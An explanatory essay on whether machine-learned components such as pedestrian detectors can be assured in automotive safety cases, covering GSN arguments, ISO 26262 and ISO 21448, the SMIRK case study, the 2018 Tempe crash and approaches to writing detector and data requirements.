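# Can Machine-Learned Components Be Assured in Safety Cases?

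## Safety cases, specifications and learned components

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. Engineers write safety cases for railways, aircraft, nuclear plants and medical devices, and increasingly for cars. An assessor or regulator reads the argument and decides whether to accept it. In ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), the UK Ministry of Defence asks for a case that is "compelling, comprehensible and valid". The practice grew out of industrial disasters. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) names three that led to calls for an explicit argument that a system is safe: the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough factory explosion of 1974 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988.

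### An argument drawn as a tree

Engineers usually draw the argument in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which originated at the University of York in the early 1990s. The Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) gives each type of element its own shape. A rectangle holds a claim, called a "goal". A parallelogram holds a "strategy", which explains how smaller claims together support a larger one. A circle holds a "solution", which points to an item of evidence such as a test report. Context boxes state the conditions under which a claim holds, and an oval marked with an A holds an assumption, which is deliberately left unsupported.

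For a car that brakes for pedestrians, a very small tree might run as follows:

- Goal: the braking system is acceptably safe on rural roads in clear daylight.
  - Context: a full description of those roads, speeds and weather conditions.
  - Strategy: argue over each hazard in turn.
    - Assumption: the hazard analysis found every credible hazard.
    - Goal: the car brakes when it is about to hit a pedestrian.
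      - Goal: the pedestrian detector misses at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres.
        - Solution: results on test images kept out of training.
      - Goal: the radar and the brakes work as designed (left undeveloped here).
    - Goal: the car does not brake hard when no pedestrian is in danger.
      - Goal: the detector raises at most one false alarm per 1,000 images.
        - Solution: the same test results.

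Each claim rests on the ones beneath it, so the argument can fail if the test results are too weak to support the 7%, or if the smaller claims are all true but together don't establish the larger one. It can also fail at the assumption, if the analysts overlooked a hazard. SCSC warns that drawing an argument in GSN does not establish its truth. The drawing makes it easier for a reader to find the step to challenge.

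### From a hazard to a requirement on one component

The 7% figure comes from SMIRK, an open-source emergency-braking system. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete safety case covering the system's learned component, meaning software whose behaviour comes from examples rather than programmed rules. SMIRK runs only in a driving simulator, and its developers stress that nobody should put it in a real vehicle. A radar finds objects ahead and a short program calculates the time to collision. If that time is under four seconds, the learned component checks the camera image for a pedestrian.

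The team began with a hazard analysis workshop, where they listed what could go wrong and rated how severe each outcome would be and how far the driver could control it. They found two hazards. The car might fail to brake for a pedestrian, which carries a high risk of death, although the driver can still brake. Or it might brake for something that is not a pedestrian. This "ghost braking" can also kill, and the driver cannot counteract it.

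What follows is a process of refinement. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, describe how car makers turn each hazard into a safety goal, which is a top-level requirement that mitigates it, then into functional and technical requirements, and finally into requirements on hardware and software. For the missed pedestrian, the chain looks like this:

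| Level | Statement |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The car fails to brake for a pedestrian in its path. |
| Safety goal | The car shall not hit a pedestrian whom timely braking would have spared. |
| System requirement | The system shall start emergency braking if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. |
| Component requirement | The detector shall identify pedestrians in all valid scenarios once the radar puts the collision less than four seconds away. |
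| Measurable target | The detector shall miss no more than 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres. |

The safety goal is an illustration, since SMIRK's documents go straight from the hazard to the system requirement. The other rows paraphrase Borg and colleagues. They checked the four-second figure against braking distances at different speeds. At SMIRK's top speed of 70 km/h, a car covers about 78 metres in that time, close to the 80-metre range that several of the other targets use.

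Each step down the table makes the requirement easier to test but also introduces a judgement. The system requirement allows no misses, while the target allows 7%, so someone has to argue that meeting the target is enough to satisfy the requirement. Part of that argument is that the camera delivers ten images a second, so missing a pedestrian in one image need not mean missing them altogether. A further target limits repeated misses. In 99% of sequences of five consecutive images, the detector may miss a pedestrian within 80 metres in at most one image.

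### Verification, validation and the V

Verification means checking that a component meets its stated requirements, while validation means checking that those requirements are the right ones for safety in the real world. A component can pass verification and still be unsafe if its requirements omit something important. SMIRK's requirements, for example, cover people in an upright pose, and its designers did not intend it to work for anyone sitting or lying on the road. A detector could meet every requirement in a car that then drives over someone who has fallen, and only validation would expose the omission.

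Car makers arrange this work in a V. Engineers work down the left arm, refining the requirements from the whole system to its architecture and then to single units of software. Programmers write the code at the bottom. Testers work up the right arm, checking the units, then the units in combination, then the whole system, each time against the requirements at the same height on the left. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) uses the V as the reference model for ISO 26262, its main standard on automotive electronics. The second edition is *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018).

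Salay and Czarnecki describe the guiding principle of ISO 26262 as a bet that if developers work carefully enough, the remaining risk from software failure will be acceptable. The standard does not set a limit on the measured error rate of software. The care required depends on a risk grade that runs from A, the lowest, to D, the highest. Engineers assign the grade to a hazard, and every requirement derived from that hazard inherits it. Salay and Czarnecki count 83 methods that the standard lists for software, from coding guidelines to types of integration testing, with stronger or weaker recommendations for each grade. The safety case then collects the hazards, the safety goals, the steps that refine those goals into requirements, and the results of verification and testing, together with an argument that the lists of hazards and requirements are adequately complete. An assessor can trace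 a piece of software back to the hazard its requirements came from.

All of this assumes a specification, which is a written statement of what a component must do for every input it may receive, including untested ones. Engineers can write a one-line specification for a program that computes time to collision from distance and speed, but, as Salay and Czarnecki point out, perhaps nobody can write a complete one for recognising a pedestrian.

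### Two standards for two sources of danger

ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctions, such as a loose camera cable, a memory fault that corrupts an image, or a programming mistake that makes the software depart from its design. Its premise is that the function would be safe if everything worked as intended. Much of what can go wrong with a pedestrian detector involves no malfunction. The detector may miss a person in a dark coat at dusk even when every part works and the software has no bugs.

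A companion standard, ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), deals with such cases. ISO has already marked it for revision. The standard covers dangers that arise from a functional insufficiency, meaning that a function works as built but not well enough. ISO (2022) divides insufficiencies into gaps in the specification, such as an uncommon road sign that the designers left out, and limits of performance, such as a sensor's short range. An insufficiency does harm only when some feature of the situation, called a triggering condition, brings it out. In one of ISO's examples, an emergency-braking system mistakes a road sign on a highway for a vehicle ahead and brakes. The insufficiency is the perception system's poor accuracy, and the triggering condition is whatever it was about that sign, in that place, that led to the error.

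The standard's introduction mentions machine learning, and its table of scope places the functional insufficiencies of AI algorithms under ISO 21448. The boundary between the standards is partly a convention. ISO concedes that functional insufficiencies could be read as a kind of systematic fault, but holds that they need their own measures. The maker of a braking system has to satisfy both standards, because the system could miss a pedestrian because of a loose cable or because the pedestrian is wearing a dark coat. ISO 21448 also requires more of validation. In Borg and colleagues' summary of the process, verification tests the hazardous scenarios that developers already know, while validation looks for unknown ones and estimates how likely a vehicle is to encounter them.

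Neither standard demands that a system be safe everywhere. Developers state an operational design domain, which ISO defines as the specific conditions under which a driving automation system is "designed to function". SMIRK's domain is deliberately narrow: single-lane asphalt roads through open green fields, clear lane markings, a speed of at most 70 km/h, no other traffic, clear daytime weather with the sun overhead, and at most one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line at under 15 km/h. In a GSN tree, this description is the context of the top goal, so the argument does not cover rain or groups of pedestrians. A narrow domain makes the safety case easier to argue but the product less useful. Drivers may still switch a system on outside its domain, which ISO classes as misuse, and developers must consider misuse they could reasonably foresee.

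### How a detector learns, and how engineers score it

Most pedestrian detectors come from supervised learning, which fits a function to examples. Developers collect many images and label each with the position of every pedestrian. They also choose a neural network, a long mathematical formula with millions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. A training program runs the network on some of the images, computes an error score from the difference between the network's outputs and the labels, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the score. It repeats this many times. SMIRK's network has about 7.5 million parameters in 191 layers, and the training program went through the data ten times. No one wrote a rule about heads or legs. A reviewer can read the training program line by line without learning how the finished detector will treat a given image, because that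 depends on the parameters.

An image's ground-truth label is the desired output for that image. For a pedestrian detector, it is usually a rectangle around each pedestrian. People often draw these boxes by hand on real footage, but SMIRK's simulator could supply the exact outline of every figure. Borg and colleagues required each box to contain the whole pedestrian and to be at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that would do so. They ran the final tests on images not used in development, which showed figures absent from the training data, including the only child in the simulator's catalogue.

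In use, the detector draws its own boxes and gives each a confidence score between 0 and 1. The developers set a threshold, and the software discards every box that scores below it. Suppose three pedestrians receive scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, while a signpost receives 0.5 and a shadow 0.2. A threshold of 0.3 detects all three pedestrians but also raises a false alarm over the signpost. Raising the threshold to 0.55 removes the false alarm but misses one pedestrian. No threshold avoids both errors, because the signpost scores higher than one of the pedestrians. Changing the threshold trades one kind of error for the other, so reducing both requires a better detector.

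The team set SMIRK's threshold at 0.448, based on results from 27,843 images, to keep false alarms within their limit of 0.1% per image. This one number sets the balance between the two hazards, and a lower value would have meant fewer missed pedestrians but more ghost braking.

To mark a predicted box right or wrong, engineers compare it with the ground-truth box by "intersection over union":

IoU = area that the two boxes share ÷ total area that they cover together

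Intersection over union, the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover, is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for separate boxes. Two boxes of the same size, one shifted sideways by a third of its width, score exactly 0.5, the threshold SMIRK's developers set for a correct detection. A predicted box that scores below 0.5 counts as a false alarm, and a labelled pedestrian with no predicted box counts as a miss. Nobody can count correct rejections because an image has no definite number of places without a pedestrian, so the target for false alarms is a number per image.

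The scores must be interpreted carefully in a safety argument. In one of SMIRK's test images, the predicted box lies on a real pedestrian but reaches an IoU of only 0.3, apparently because a single pixel below the person's arm stretched the ground-truth box. The test counted this detection as a false alarm, although braking would have been the right response if the person had been on a collision course. Borg and colleagues conclude that tests on single images cannot replace tests of the whole braking system.

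### Whether such a component can be assured

Researchers and engineers disagree about whether a safety case can justify relying on a learned component, such as a pedestrian detector, when a missed detection may kill someone. Sceptics argue that the detector cannot be verified because there is no specification of a pedestrian to check it against. Supporters of a life-cycle argument, such as the six-stage method AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), hold that sound reasoning about the data, training and tests is enough. Researchers in formal verification want to prove mathematically that a trained network has certain stated properties. Some engineers would rather rely on a simpler safeguard that monitors the learned component and intervenes when a safety condition is about to fail. Others would assess the whole system, arguing that the car has to be safe, not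 the detector.

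## The view that a learned component has no specification to check it against

The sceptical argument begins with the V. If the written description at one level is missing, the trail from the software back to the hazard breaks at that point. For a pedestrian detector, the argument runs:

1. To assure software by the established route, engineers refine each safety goal into complete specifications and check every refinement, down to the code, against the level above.
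2. Nobody can define "pedestrian" completely by rules.
3. Developers use machine learning for this task because they cannot write the rules.
4. So engineers have no complete specification against which to check the trained detector.

### Where the chain of refinement breaks

Spanfelner, Richter and colleagues made this argument before the current generation of self-driving cars, in *Challenges in applying the ISO 26262 for driver assistance systems* (2012), shortly after the first edition of the standard appeared. They worked for the testing company TÜV SÜD and the car supplier Bosch, and they were concerned with any function that has to interpret its surroundings, whether or not it learns.

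They start from the premise that engineers need some knowledge of the world to get from one level of the V to the next. An airbag must open in an accident, but software cannot read "accident" from a sensor, so designers substitute "acceleration above a certain value in a certain direction". In a case that reached Germany's Federal Court, a pothole produced that acceleration, the airbag opened, and an accident followed. The specification was complete, since it fixed an output for every reading. The error was in the designers' overly simple picture of an accident, not in the software.

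The defect is different in object recognition, where developers have samples but no rule, even an oversimplified one, that covers every input. Spanfelner and colleagues point out that thousands of hours of labelled driving video still cover only a small part of all possible driving situations and leave the rest unspecified. Developers fill the gap by choosing a general-purpose formula and tuning it until it fits the samples. The danger is that a formula can fit the samples but be unable to fit the rest. For example, a straight line fitted to a few points from a wave may pass close to every point, but no choice of slope and height will make it follow the wave.

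This leaves a gap in the V between the safety requirements on the system and those on the software. Below this gap, tests can establish that the learning program works and that each artificial neuron computes correctly, but not whether the car will brake for a person. The finished network is "correct by construction" for the sample data, but somebody still has to show that it is adequate for the safety goal.

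Spanfelner and colleagues argue that a detector is worse off than the airbag, even if every specification is imperfect. The airbag's designers had their rule before they built anything, and could have asked what else causes such a jolt. With samples alone, nobody can judge in advance how the finished component will fill the gaps, because the rule does not exist until training ends.

*Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation* (Koopman and Wagner, 2016) extended the concern to fully automated vehicles. Koopman and Wagner saw significant challenges in certifying the algorithms behind high-level autonomy and thought it more feasible to design the system so that existing software safety methods could apply, for example by pairing the complex functions with a simpler monitor. Salay and Czarnecki then gave the argument its usual current form, with the pedestrian as the example. They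 cite evidence that rules can only partly specify human categories and that people also need examples. They add a second obstacle besides the missing specification, which is that nobody can read a neural network's reasoning from its parameters.

SMIRK's target of missing at most 7% of pedestrians limits how often the detector may be wrong, but it does not specify the right answer for a particular image. The target does not define "pedestrian", so whoever drew the bounding boxes decided what counted as one.

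### Why a training set is no substitute

If the labels carry the meaning, perhaps the labelled data are the specification. *Engineering problems in machine learning systems* (2019) considers a version of this idea, in which test data specify the requirements and training data specify the design, but concludes that learned models lack both specifications. Salay and Czarnecki explain why the training set cannot serve as a specification.

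A specification covers inputs nobody has tried. The rule for time to collision gives an answer for every distance and closing speed, whereas a set of 100,000 labelled images gives answers only for those images. There are 2^100, or about 10^30, possible black-and-white images of just ten by ten pixels. Nearly all of them are meaningless speckle, but the possible views of a street from a full-size camera still far outnumber the images in any collection.

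The collection also may not be typical of what the car will meet. A team that gathers its images in one city over one summer will have few images of people in heavy coats. Dangerous situations are often rare, so even a typical set may contain few of them. Suppose that a child steps out from behind a van in one image in 50,000. A typical set of 100,000 images contains about two such scenes, and a detector that misses both loses only 0.002 percentage points on its overall score. Developers should add more of these scenes, but the set is then no longer typical, so the detector's raw error rate on it no longer estimates the error rate in use.

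Good results on the training set are also weak evidence, because training is designed to produce them. The network may have achieved them by relying on an incidental pattern. For example, if every pedestrian in the training images stands on grass, the network may depend on the grass to detect pedestrians. Test images kept out of training give a better check, provided they do not share the same pattern. But they are still a finite sample, and Salay and Czarnecki add that the inputs a car encounters can drift away from the training data over the years.

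### Labelling rules and development in rounds

A good deal of the missing specification ends up in the instructions to the people who label the images. These have to answer questions that the word "pedestrian" leaves open:

- A wheelchair user is on the pavement and crosses at crossings, but does not have a walking person's outline. If the labellers leave her out, training pushes the network towards ignoring people like her.
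- A person pushing a bicycle could count as a pedestrian, as a cyclist, or as a pedestrian beside a separate object. The box might enclose the bicycle or stop at the person's hands.
- A reflection in a shop window looks like a person and is not one. With a label, it teaches the detector to report people inside the glass. Without one, it may teach the detector to discount real people who stand in front of a window.

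Two teams could start from the same written requirement, answer these questions differently, and build detectors that give different results for who is on the road, even though each detector could pass its own team's tests.

The answers also change as the work goes on, because teams build detectors in rounds. They collect images, label them, train a network, look for its failures, correct or extend the labels, and train again. Suppose a team first tells its labellers to draw a box around "every person on foot". In trials the detector misses a wheelchair user, so the team changes the wording to "every person not in a vehicle", adds 2,000 new images and reviews the old ones. The new wording changes what the detector is supposed to do and raises the question of whether someone on a mobility scooter should get a box.

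Engineers revise ordinary specifications too, and Spanfelner and colleagues accept that a team may postpone decisions about behaviour until late in development. But a reviewer can usually trace which functions a changed line of ordinary code affects. Retraining can alter every parameter at once, so a network retrained to find wheelchair users may start to miss people it found before. The team has to repeat its old tests, and those tests lose some of their value each time. Once developers have studied the failures on a set of test images and collected data to fix them, the images have helped shape the network and are no longer an independent check.

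A team can freeze the instructions, the data and the network before release and write its safety case about that version, which gives an assessor something stable to examine. But the frozen version still has no rule for images outside the dataset, and the next serious failure on the road will lead to another round of revisions.

### How much of the standard remains usable

Salay and Czarnecki tried to measure the damage. They asked which of ISO 26262's methods of verification and testing would remain applicable if the specification were missing, and which if nobody could interpret the implementation. For each risk grade *a* they computed a score:

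S(a) = Σ C(m) × R(m, a) ÷ Σ R(m, a)

Both sums run over all methods *m* of one type, either verification or testing. R(m, a) is the weight of the recommendation, 1 for "recommended" and 2 for "highly recommended". C(m) is 1 if the method remains applicable and 0 if it does not. Suppose that a grade had only three methods, two of them highly recommended and one recommended, and that one of the highly recommended methods became useless. The score would be (2 + 1) ÷ (2 + 2 + 1), or 0.6. Averaged over the four grades, the real scores were:

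| Condition | Verification | Testing |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but people can interpret the implementation | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| A specification, but nobody can interpret the implementation | 0.26 | 0.97 |

Losing the specification rules out about half of each kind of method, by weight. An unreadable implementation hardly affects testing, because a tester needs only inputs and outputs, but it rules out about three quarters of verification, which includes code inspections and walkthroughs.

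The table omits the case that matters most here, a neural network that detects pedestrians, which has no complete specification and is also hard to interpret. Salay and Czarnecki remark that a person could inspect a readable pedestrian classifier and spot bad logic without any specification, because everyone is an expert at recognising pedestrians. People cannot check a neural network this way because they cannot read its logic.

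Their figures do limit what the missing row could contain. A method that survives the loss of both must survive the loss of each, so at most 0.26 of verification and 0.52 of testing can remain. Testing probably stays close to 0.52, since interpretability accounts for only 0.03 of its weight. Verification could be anywhere from 0 to 0.26.

These numbers count methods, with a weight of 2 for those the standard recommends more strongly, and do not measure how many dangerous faults each method would have caught. They also treat whether a method "remains applicable" as a yes-or-no question, though it is often a matter of degree.

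The scores are also based on the 2011 edition of ISO 26262, which was in force when Salay and Czarnecki published in August 2018. The second edition followed later that year. Before its release, the trade outlet Automotive IQ noted in *What challenges does autonomous driving pose to ISO 26262 Part II?* that it would not address autonomous driving as such. ISO has since published ISO/PAS 8800, a separate document on AI in road vehicles, so the scores do not cover all the guidance a car maker can now use.

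### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car struck and killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road away from any crosswalk. The car was a Volvo that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own sensors and software. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash and used the car's records to reconstruct how the software had classified her.

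The software could classify an object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other". It first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 350 feet (107 metres) away.

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
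| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; emergency |

NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* describes how the software used an object's class to predict where it would go. The software normally predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along the lane. It assigned no goal to an object classed as "other", so it treated the object as stationary and disregarded it unless it was directly in the car's path. Whenever the class changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions. Although the woman was walking steadily across the road, the software treated her as an object with no history of movement each time it changed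 her class.

The design also gave pedestrians no goal of crossing the road unless they were near a crosswalk. The system never classed her as a pedestrian, and in its account of the recorded data, NTSB says this was because she was away from a crosswalk. In its later analysis, NTSB says that the system could identify pedestrians in such places but would not expect them to cross. The later version fits the rest of the design better, since the software could predict a crossing from a pedestrian's observed speed, as long as it kept classing the person as a pedestrian.

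When the software finally recognised an emergency, it delayed braking for one second. Uber had built in this delay because it feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. By then, hard braking could no longer prevent the collision, and the design did not allow hard braking just to reduce the impact. The car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph. The human operator, whose job was to take over, had been streaming a television show on her phone. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force, and it also criticised Uber's safety culture.

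The crash partly supports the sceptics. A woman wheeling a bicycle falls between two classes, and the software had more than five seconds to classify her but did not settle on the right one. But the *Vehicle Automation Report* does not describe how Uber trained its classifier or labelled people wheeling bicycles, so the crash is not proof that a missing definition caused the misclassification.

Much of the rest of what went wrong was in rules that people had written. The requirement to expect pedestrians to cross anywhere can be written in one line. Uber's operators told investigators that they sometimes encountered people crossing outside crosswalks, and their training covered this. The NTSB thought Uber should have anticipated the risk. This was a failure of validation, and it would have been one even in a car with no learned component.

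Uber later changed the software to allow for jaywalking and to keep an object's past positions when its class changed. The company told the NTSB that it had run a newer version on the sensor data from the crash. In that simulation, the software recognised the woman as a pedestrian at about 88 metres and began to brake more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. Although Uber ran the test itself, on a case its engineers already knew, the result suggests that better-written rules can make a misclassification less dangerous, even if nobody can specify the classes completely.

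### What the argument rules out

Some judgement about what an object is seems hard to avoid, at least if the car is not to brake constantly. A developer might have the car brake for any solid object so that nobody has to define a pedestrian. But Spanfelner and colleagues describe how a braking system that relies on radar alone may mistake a drink can or a manhole cover for a car and brake in front of following traffic.

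The argument rules out the established way of assuring a component like this. It doesn't follow that every way is ruled out, and the engineers who developed the argument proposed alternatives. Spanfelner and colleagues propose accepting that the function will sometimes fail and showing that it fails rarely enough. The developer lists the factors that disturb recognition, combines them in a test suite, and measures how often the sensor errs. The developer then estimates how often such an error would coincide with the other conditions needed for harm, compares the resulting rate, with a stated level of confidence, to an agreed acceptable rate, and keeps monitoring after the car goes on sale. This approach has a precedent, because ISO 26262 already treats random hardware faults quantitatively. Salay and Czarnecki want to adapt the standard and to write partial specifications where complete ones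 aren't achievable.

A sceptic can still object that the test suite is only as good as the list of disturbing factors, and that no specification exists to show the list is complete. A team could carefully test darkness, rain and dark clothing and never think of a person pushing a bicycle. The pass mark is a second difficulty, because Spanfelner and colleagues would at first leave it to the company responsible for the system, in the hope that the industry would later agree on one. The approach still has value, but its conclusion rests on judgement and sampling, whereas the old route promised a check of every step.

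Defenders of learned components also reply that society licenses human drivers without a specification. An examiner watches a short drive and the state accepts the result, although the examiner has no written definition of a pedestrian and does not inspect the candidate's brain. If trusting anything near pedestrians required a complete specification, they argue, nobody could hold a licence.

The reply refutes the claim that assurance always needs a specification, but it is a much weaker reason to trust a particular detector. A short driving test can be enough because the examiner already knows that the candidate has spent years recognising people and will not lose sight of a woman because she is holding a bicycle. The test checks the few skills that vary among people with that background. A network lacks that background and can perform perfectly for an hour, then fail on a scene that no human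 would find difficult, so an hour of good driving supports a much weaker conclusion about it.

The comparison with human drivers is weaker still because one driver's weakness endangers the people near one car, while a maker may install the same network, with the same weakness, in a hundred thousand cars. A fair equivalent of the driving test would therefore have to be far longer and more varied, and it would need some written account of what the detector must get right.

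## Whether requirements for detecting a pedestrian can be written down

Requirements for a detector can state from how far away, how often and how precisely it must find a pedestrian, without defining what a pedestrian is. In *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings* (2020), Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues at Bosch and the University of York wrote such requirements for a self-driving car approaching a crossing. They recorded a reason for nearly every requirement, so a reader can check their work.

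### From stopping the car to finding a person at 50 metres

They begin with a requirement on the whole car, which they call Ego: "Ego shall stop at the crossing if a pedestrian is crossing." The car drives in daylight on UK roads in variable weather, and a stereo camera sends the detector 30 images a second. To keep the example simple, they assume that people cross only at the crossing, and they leave out the opposite hazard of unnecessary stops. They then derive five requirements on the detector:

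| Requirement on the detector | Reason given |
|---|---|
| When the car is 50 metres from the crossing, identify pedestrians on or close to it. | This is the last point at which the car can decide to stop comfortably. |
| Miss no object in more than 1 of 5 images. | Computing power is limited, and the next component ignores changes that last a single image. |
| Locate each pedestrian to within 50 cm. | This leaves a sufficient safety margin. |
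| Perform as required in every situation within the operational design domain. | Outside it, the car hands over to the driver or to a fail-safe mode. |
| Perform as required despite defined component failures. | Parts degrade, and lenses get scratched. |

The 50 metres comes from a short calculation. Gauerhof and colleagues assume a speed of 60 km/h and say that comfortable braking on a damp road takes off about 20 km/h every second, so the car stops in three seconds. Its average speed over those seconds is 30 km/h, or 8.33 metres per second:

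braking distance = 8.33 m/s × 3 s = 25 m

That is half the stated figure. At 60 km/h, the car would cover the other 25 metres in 1.5 seconds, which would be a sensible allowance for the software to confirm a detection and the brakes to respond. But Gauerhof and colleagues mention no such allowance and write only that the car will take around 50 metres to stop comfortably. Perhaps someone multiplied the initial speed by three seconds, which gives exactly 50 metres, without accounting for the car slowing down. Or perhaps they assumed gentler braking, since a car that loses 10 km/h per second also needs exactly 50 metres to stop.

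The explanation matters to anyone who uses the number. If the number includes 1.5 seconds for a reaction, the detector and brakes have some spare time. If the car really brakes at 10 km/h per second, they have none, and a half-second delay carries the car eight metres too far. The explanations also give different distances at other speeds. At 80 km/h, the first gives 78 metres and the other two give 89.

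Gauerhof and colleagues define "close to" the crossing as within one metre, and assume that anyone farther away will not cross before the car arrives. This second premise is easier to fault. At 60 km/h the car covers 50 metres in three seconds, and a person walking at a normal 1.4 metres per second covers about four metres in that time. Someone three metres from the kerb could therefore be on the crossing when the car gets there. The detector may well pick them up in later images, but by then the car will be too close to stop comfortably.

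The limit of one miss in five could apply to every run of five images or to the average over all images. Under the second reading, the detector might miss a person in six consecutive images. The stated reason explains why a single missed image is harmless, but not why the limit should be one in five. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) shows how engineers could derive such a number. Its example is a detector that must recognise signs from a moving aircraft in time for the aircraft to stop. The time available for raising an alert and the detector's processing rate give a window of 12 images, and the system confirms a sign once enough of those images contain a detection. Only testing can establish how likely several misses are to occur close together.

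A requirement to "detect pedestrians reliably" would have hidden all of these problems. Engineers call a requirement traceable when they have recorded which higher requirement it serves and why. An assessor can use that record to recalculate the number, though the record doesn't guarantee that the number is right.

### What the requirements showed about a data set

Gauerhof and colleagues then derive 14 requirements on the data, under four headings. The data must be relevant, with images of UK types of crossing, taken from a vehicle with a camera like the car's own. They must be complete, with a sufficient range of weather, pedestrians, distances, partly hidden people and effects of component failures. They must be accurate, so that every pedestrian has a label and a box that fits within 10%, the same rule that SMIRK's developers used. They must also be balanced, with no relevant group under-represented.

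The box rule comes from the 50 cm limit on position. If a labeller's box cut off an arm, a detector could match the box closely and still misplace the person by more than the limit allows. For an adult 1.7 metres tall, a box 10% too tall is out by only 17 cm, but software that judged distance purely from the box's height would place that adult about 4.5 metres too near at a true distance of 50 metres. A stereo camera can measure depth in other ways, but the requirements do not divide the 50 cm allowance between the detector and the rest of the system.

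They then compared these requirements with JAAD, a public collection of driving videos from North America and Eastern Europe. It passed on the type and position of the camera and failed on most of the rest:

- None of the footage came from the UK, and it showed no pelican crossings, a British type with signals.
- It included children and a man pushing a buggy, but nobody with a disability, nobody running and nobody with an umbrella. It also lacked variety in skin colour and ethnicity.
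- It included snow and rain but not fog, which the car's domain covers.
- Most of the pedestrians were very close to the camera, although the detector has to find people 50 metres away.
- It had no images that showed the effects of component failures, and no record of how anyone had checked the boxes.

A detector trained on JAAD did correspondingly badly. Gauerhof and colleagues measured its log-average miss rate, which averages the share of pedestrians missed over a range of false-alarm rates. The rate was 29.03% for all pedestrians more than 50 pixels tall, 46.78% for those between 50 and 75 pixels, and only 7.96% for unobstructed pedestrians between 100 and 200 pixels. Distant pedestrians look smaller, so the 46.78% rate is the most relevant to the 50-metre requirement, and the overall rate obscures it.

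They could not test the one-in-five limit because they had no system for running the detector on video as the car would. They also could not test the effect of a worn camera. They could not test performance in new places either, because the images came from only five locations, and mostly from one. They had expected a public data set to fall short, and their requirements let them list the specific images to collect and tests to run.

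### The word "sufficient"

Each of the five completeness requirements contains the word "sufficient", as in a "sufficient range of pedestrians". Gauerhof and colleagues name some attributes that should vary, including age, size, gait, pose and the number of people, but do not say how many examples of each would be enough.

A team could write the requirement as a table of minimum image counts for each combination of factors, but the table grows quickly. Six factors with five values each give 15,625 combinations, and 100 images of each would mean more than 1.5 million images. Someone has to decide which combinations the team can leave out.

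A better way is to define "sufficient" by how well the detector performs. Gauerhof and colleagues suggest comparing how well it finds people in groups with how well it finds people alone, and collecting more images of groups if it does worse on them. The data are then sufficient for a given kind of pedestrian when the detector meets its target on that kind, which a team can test. This makes clear how much data is enough, but the list of kinds is still vague.

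The word has since appeared in standards. According to *PCICF* (2025), a paper on classifying pedestrian crossings, ISO's document on AI in road vehicles mentions "diversity and sufficiency" of training and test data in size, age and pose. Speed is not one of those factors, but the paper also cites an example from ISO 21448 in which a detector ignores someone on a skateboard because they move faster than the people walking in its training data.

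The requirement to cope with "all situations" has a similar weakness. *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (2025) rewrites it by attaching a named list of operating conditions to the 50-metre requirement. Engineers can then test the detector under each condition, though they still have to compile the list.

### Conditions that every correct detector must meet

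Data requirements concern the examples, but the sceptics' complaint was about inputs nobody has tried. For these, Salay and Czarnecki propose partial specifications, which are conditions that every input and output of the detector must satisfy, even if they don't determine the right answer for every image. They would have ISO 26262 call for the strongest partial specification that engineers can write, together with requirements on the data.

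One kind is a sufficient condition: anything with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, properly connected and standing, is a pedestrian. Another is a necessary condition: a pedestrian is less than eight feet (2.4 metres) tall. A third kind is an invariant, a change to the input that should leave the answer alone. If *F* is the detector and *g* is the change, then for every image *I*:

F(g(I)) = F(I)

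Here *g* might move the image one pixel to the right or add snow. Such a rule covers any number of untested images, and engineers can also use it to generate training examples or to choose a type of network.

The first kind has what Salay and Czarnecki call a grounding problem. A computer receives pixels, and nobody can define "leg" or "torso" in pixels any better than "pedestrian". They suggest describing the body with a jointed model that software can fit to an image, but such a model is partly learned from examples. The height limit is easier to measure but has exceptions, such as a tall man with a child on his shoulders. They claim only that it holds with high likelihood.

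An invariant also fails unless it states how much change the detector must tolerate. Suppose a rule requires that whenever the detector reports a pedestrian in an image, it must still report one after the image is shifted one pixel to the right. If an image 1,280 pixels wide is shifted 1,280 times, the pedestrian is no longer in the picture, but the rule still requires the detector to report one. Adding snow causes the same problem, because enough of it will hide anyone.

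### Using human eyesight to set the limit

Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) argue in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* that if a change to an image doesn't affect people's decisions, it should not affect the software's either. They use experiments to measure how much an image can change before people's decisions are affected.

They first needed a common scale for changes as different as frost and blur. Theirs uses VIF, an existing measure of how much of an image's visual information survives a change:

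visual change = 0 if people cannot see the change or it improves the image; otherwise 1 − VIF

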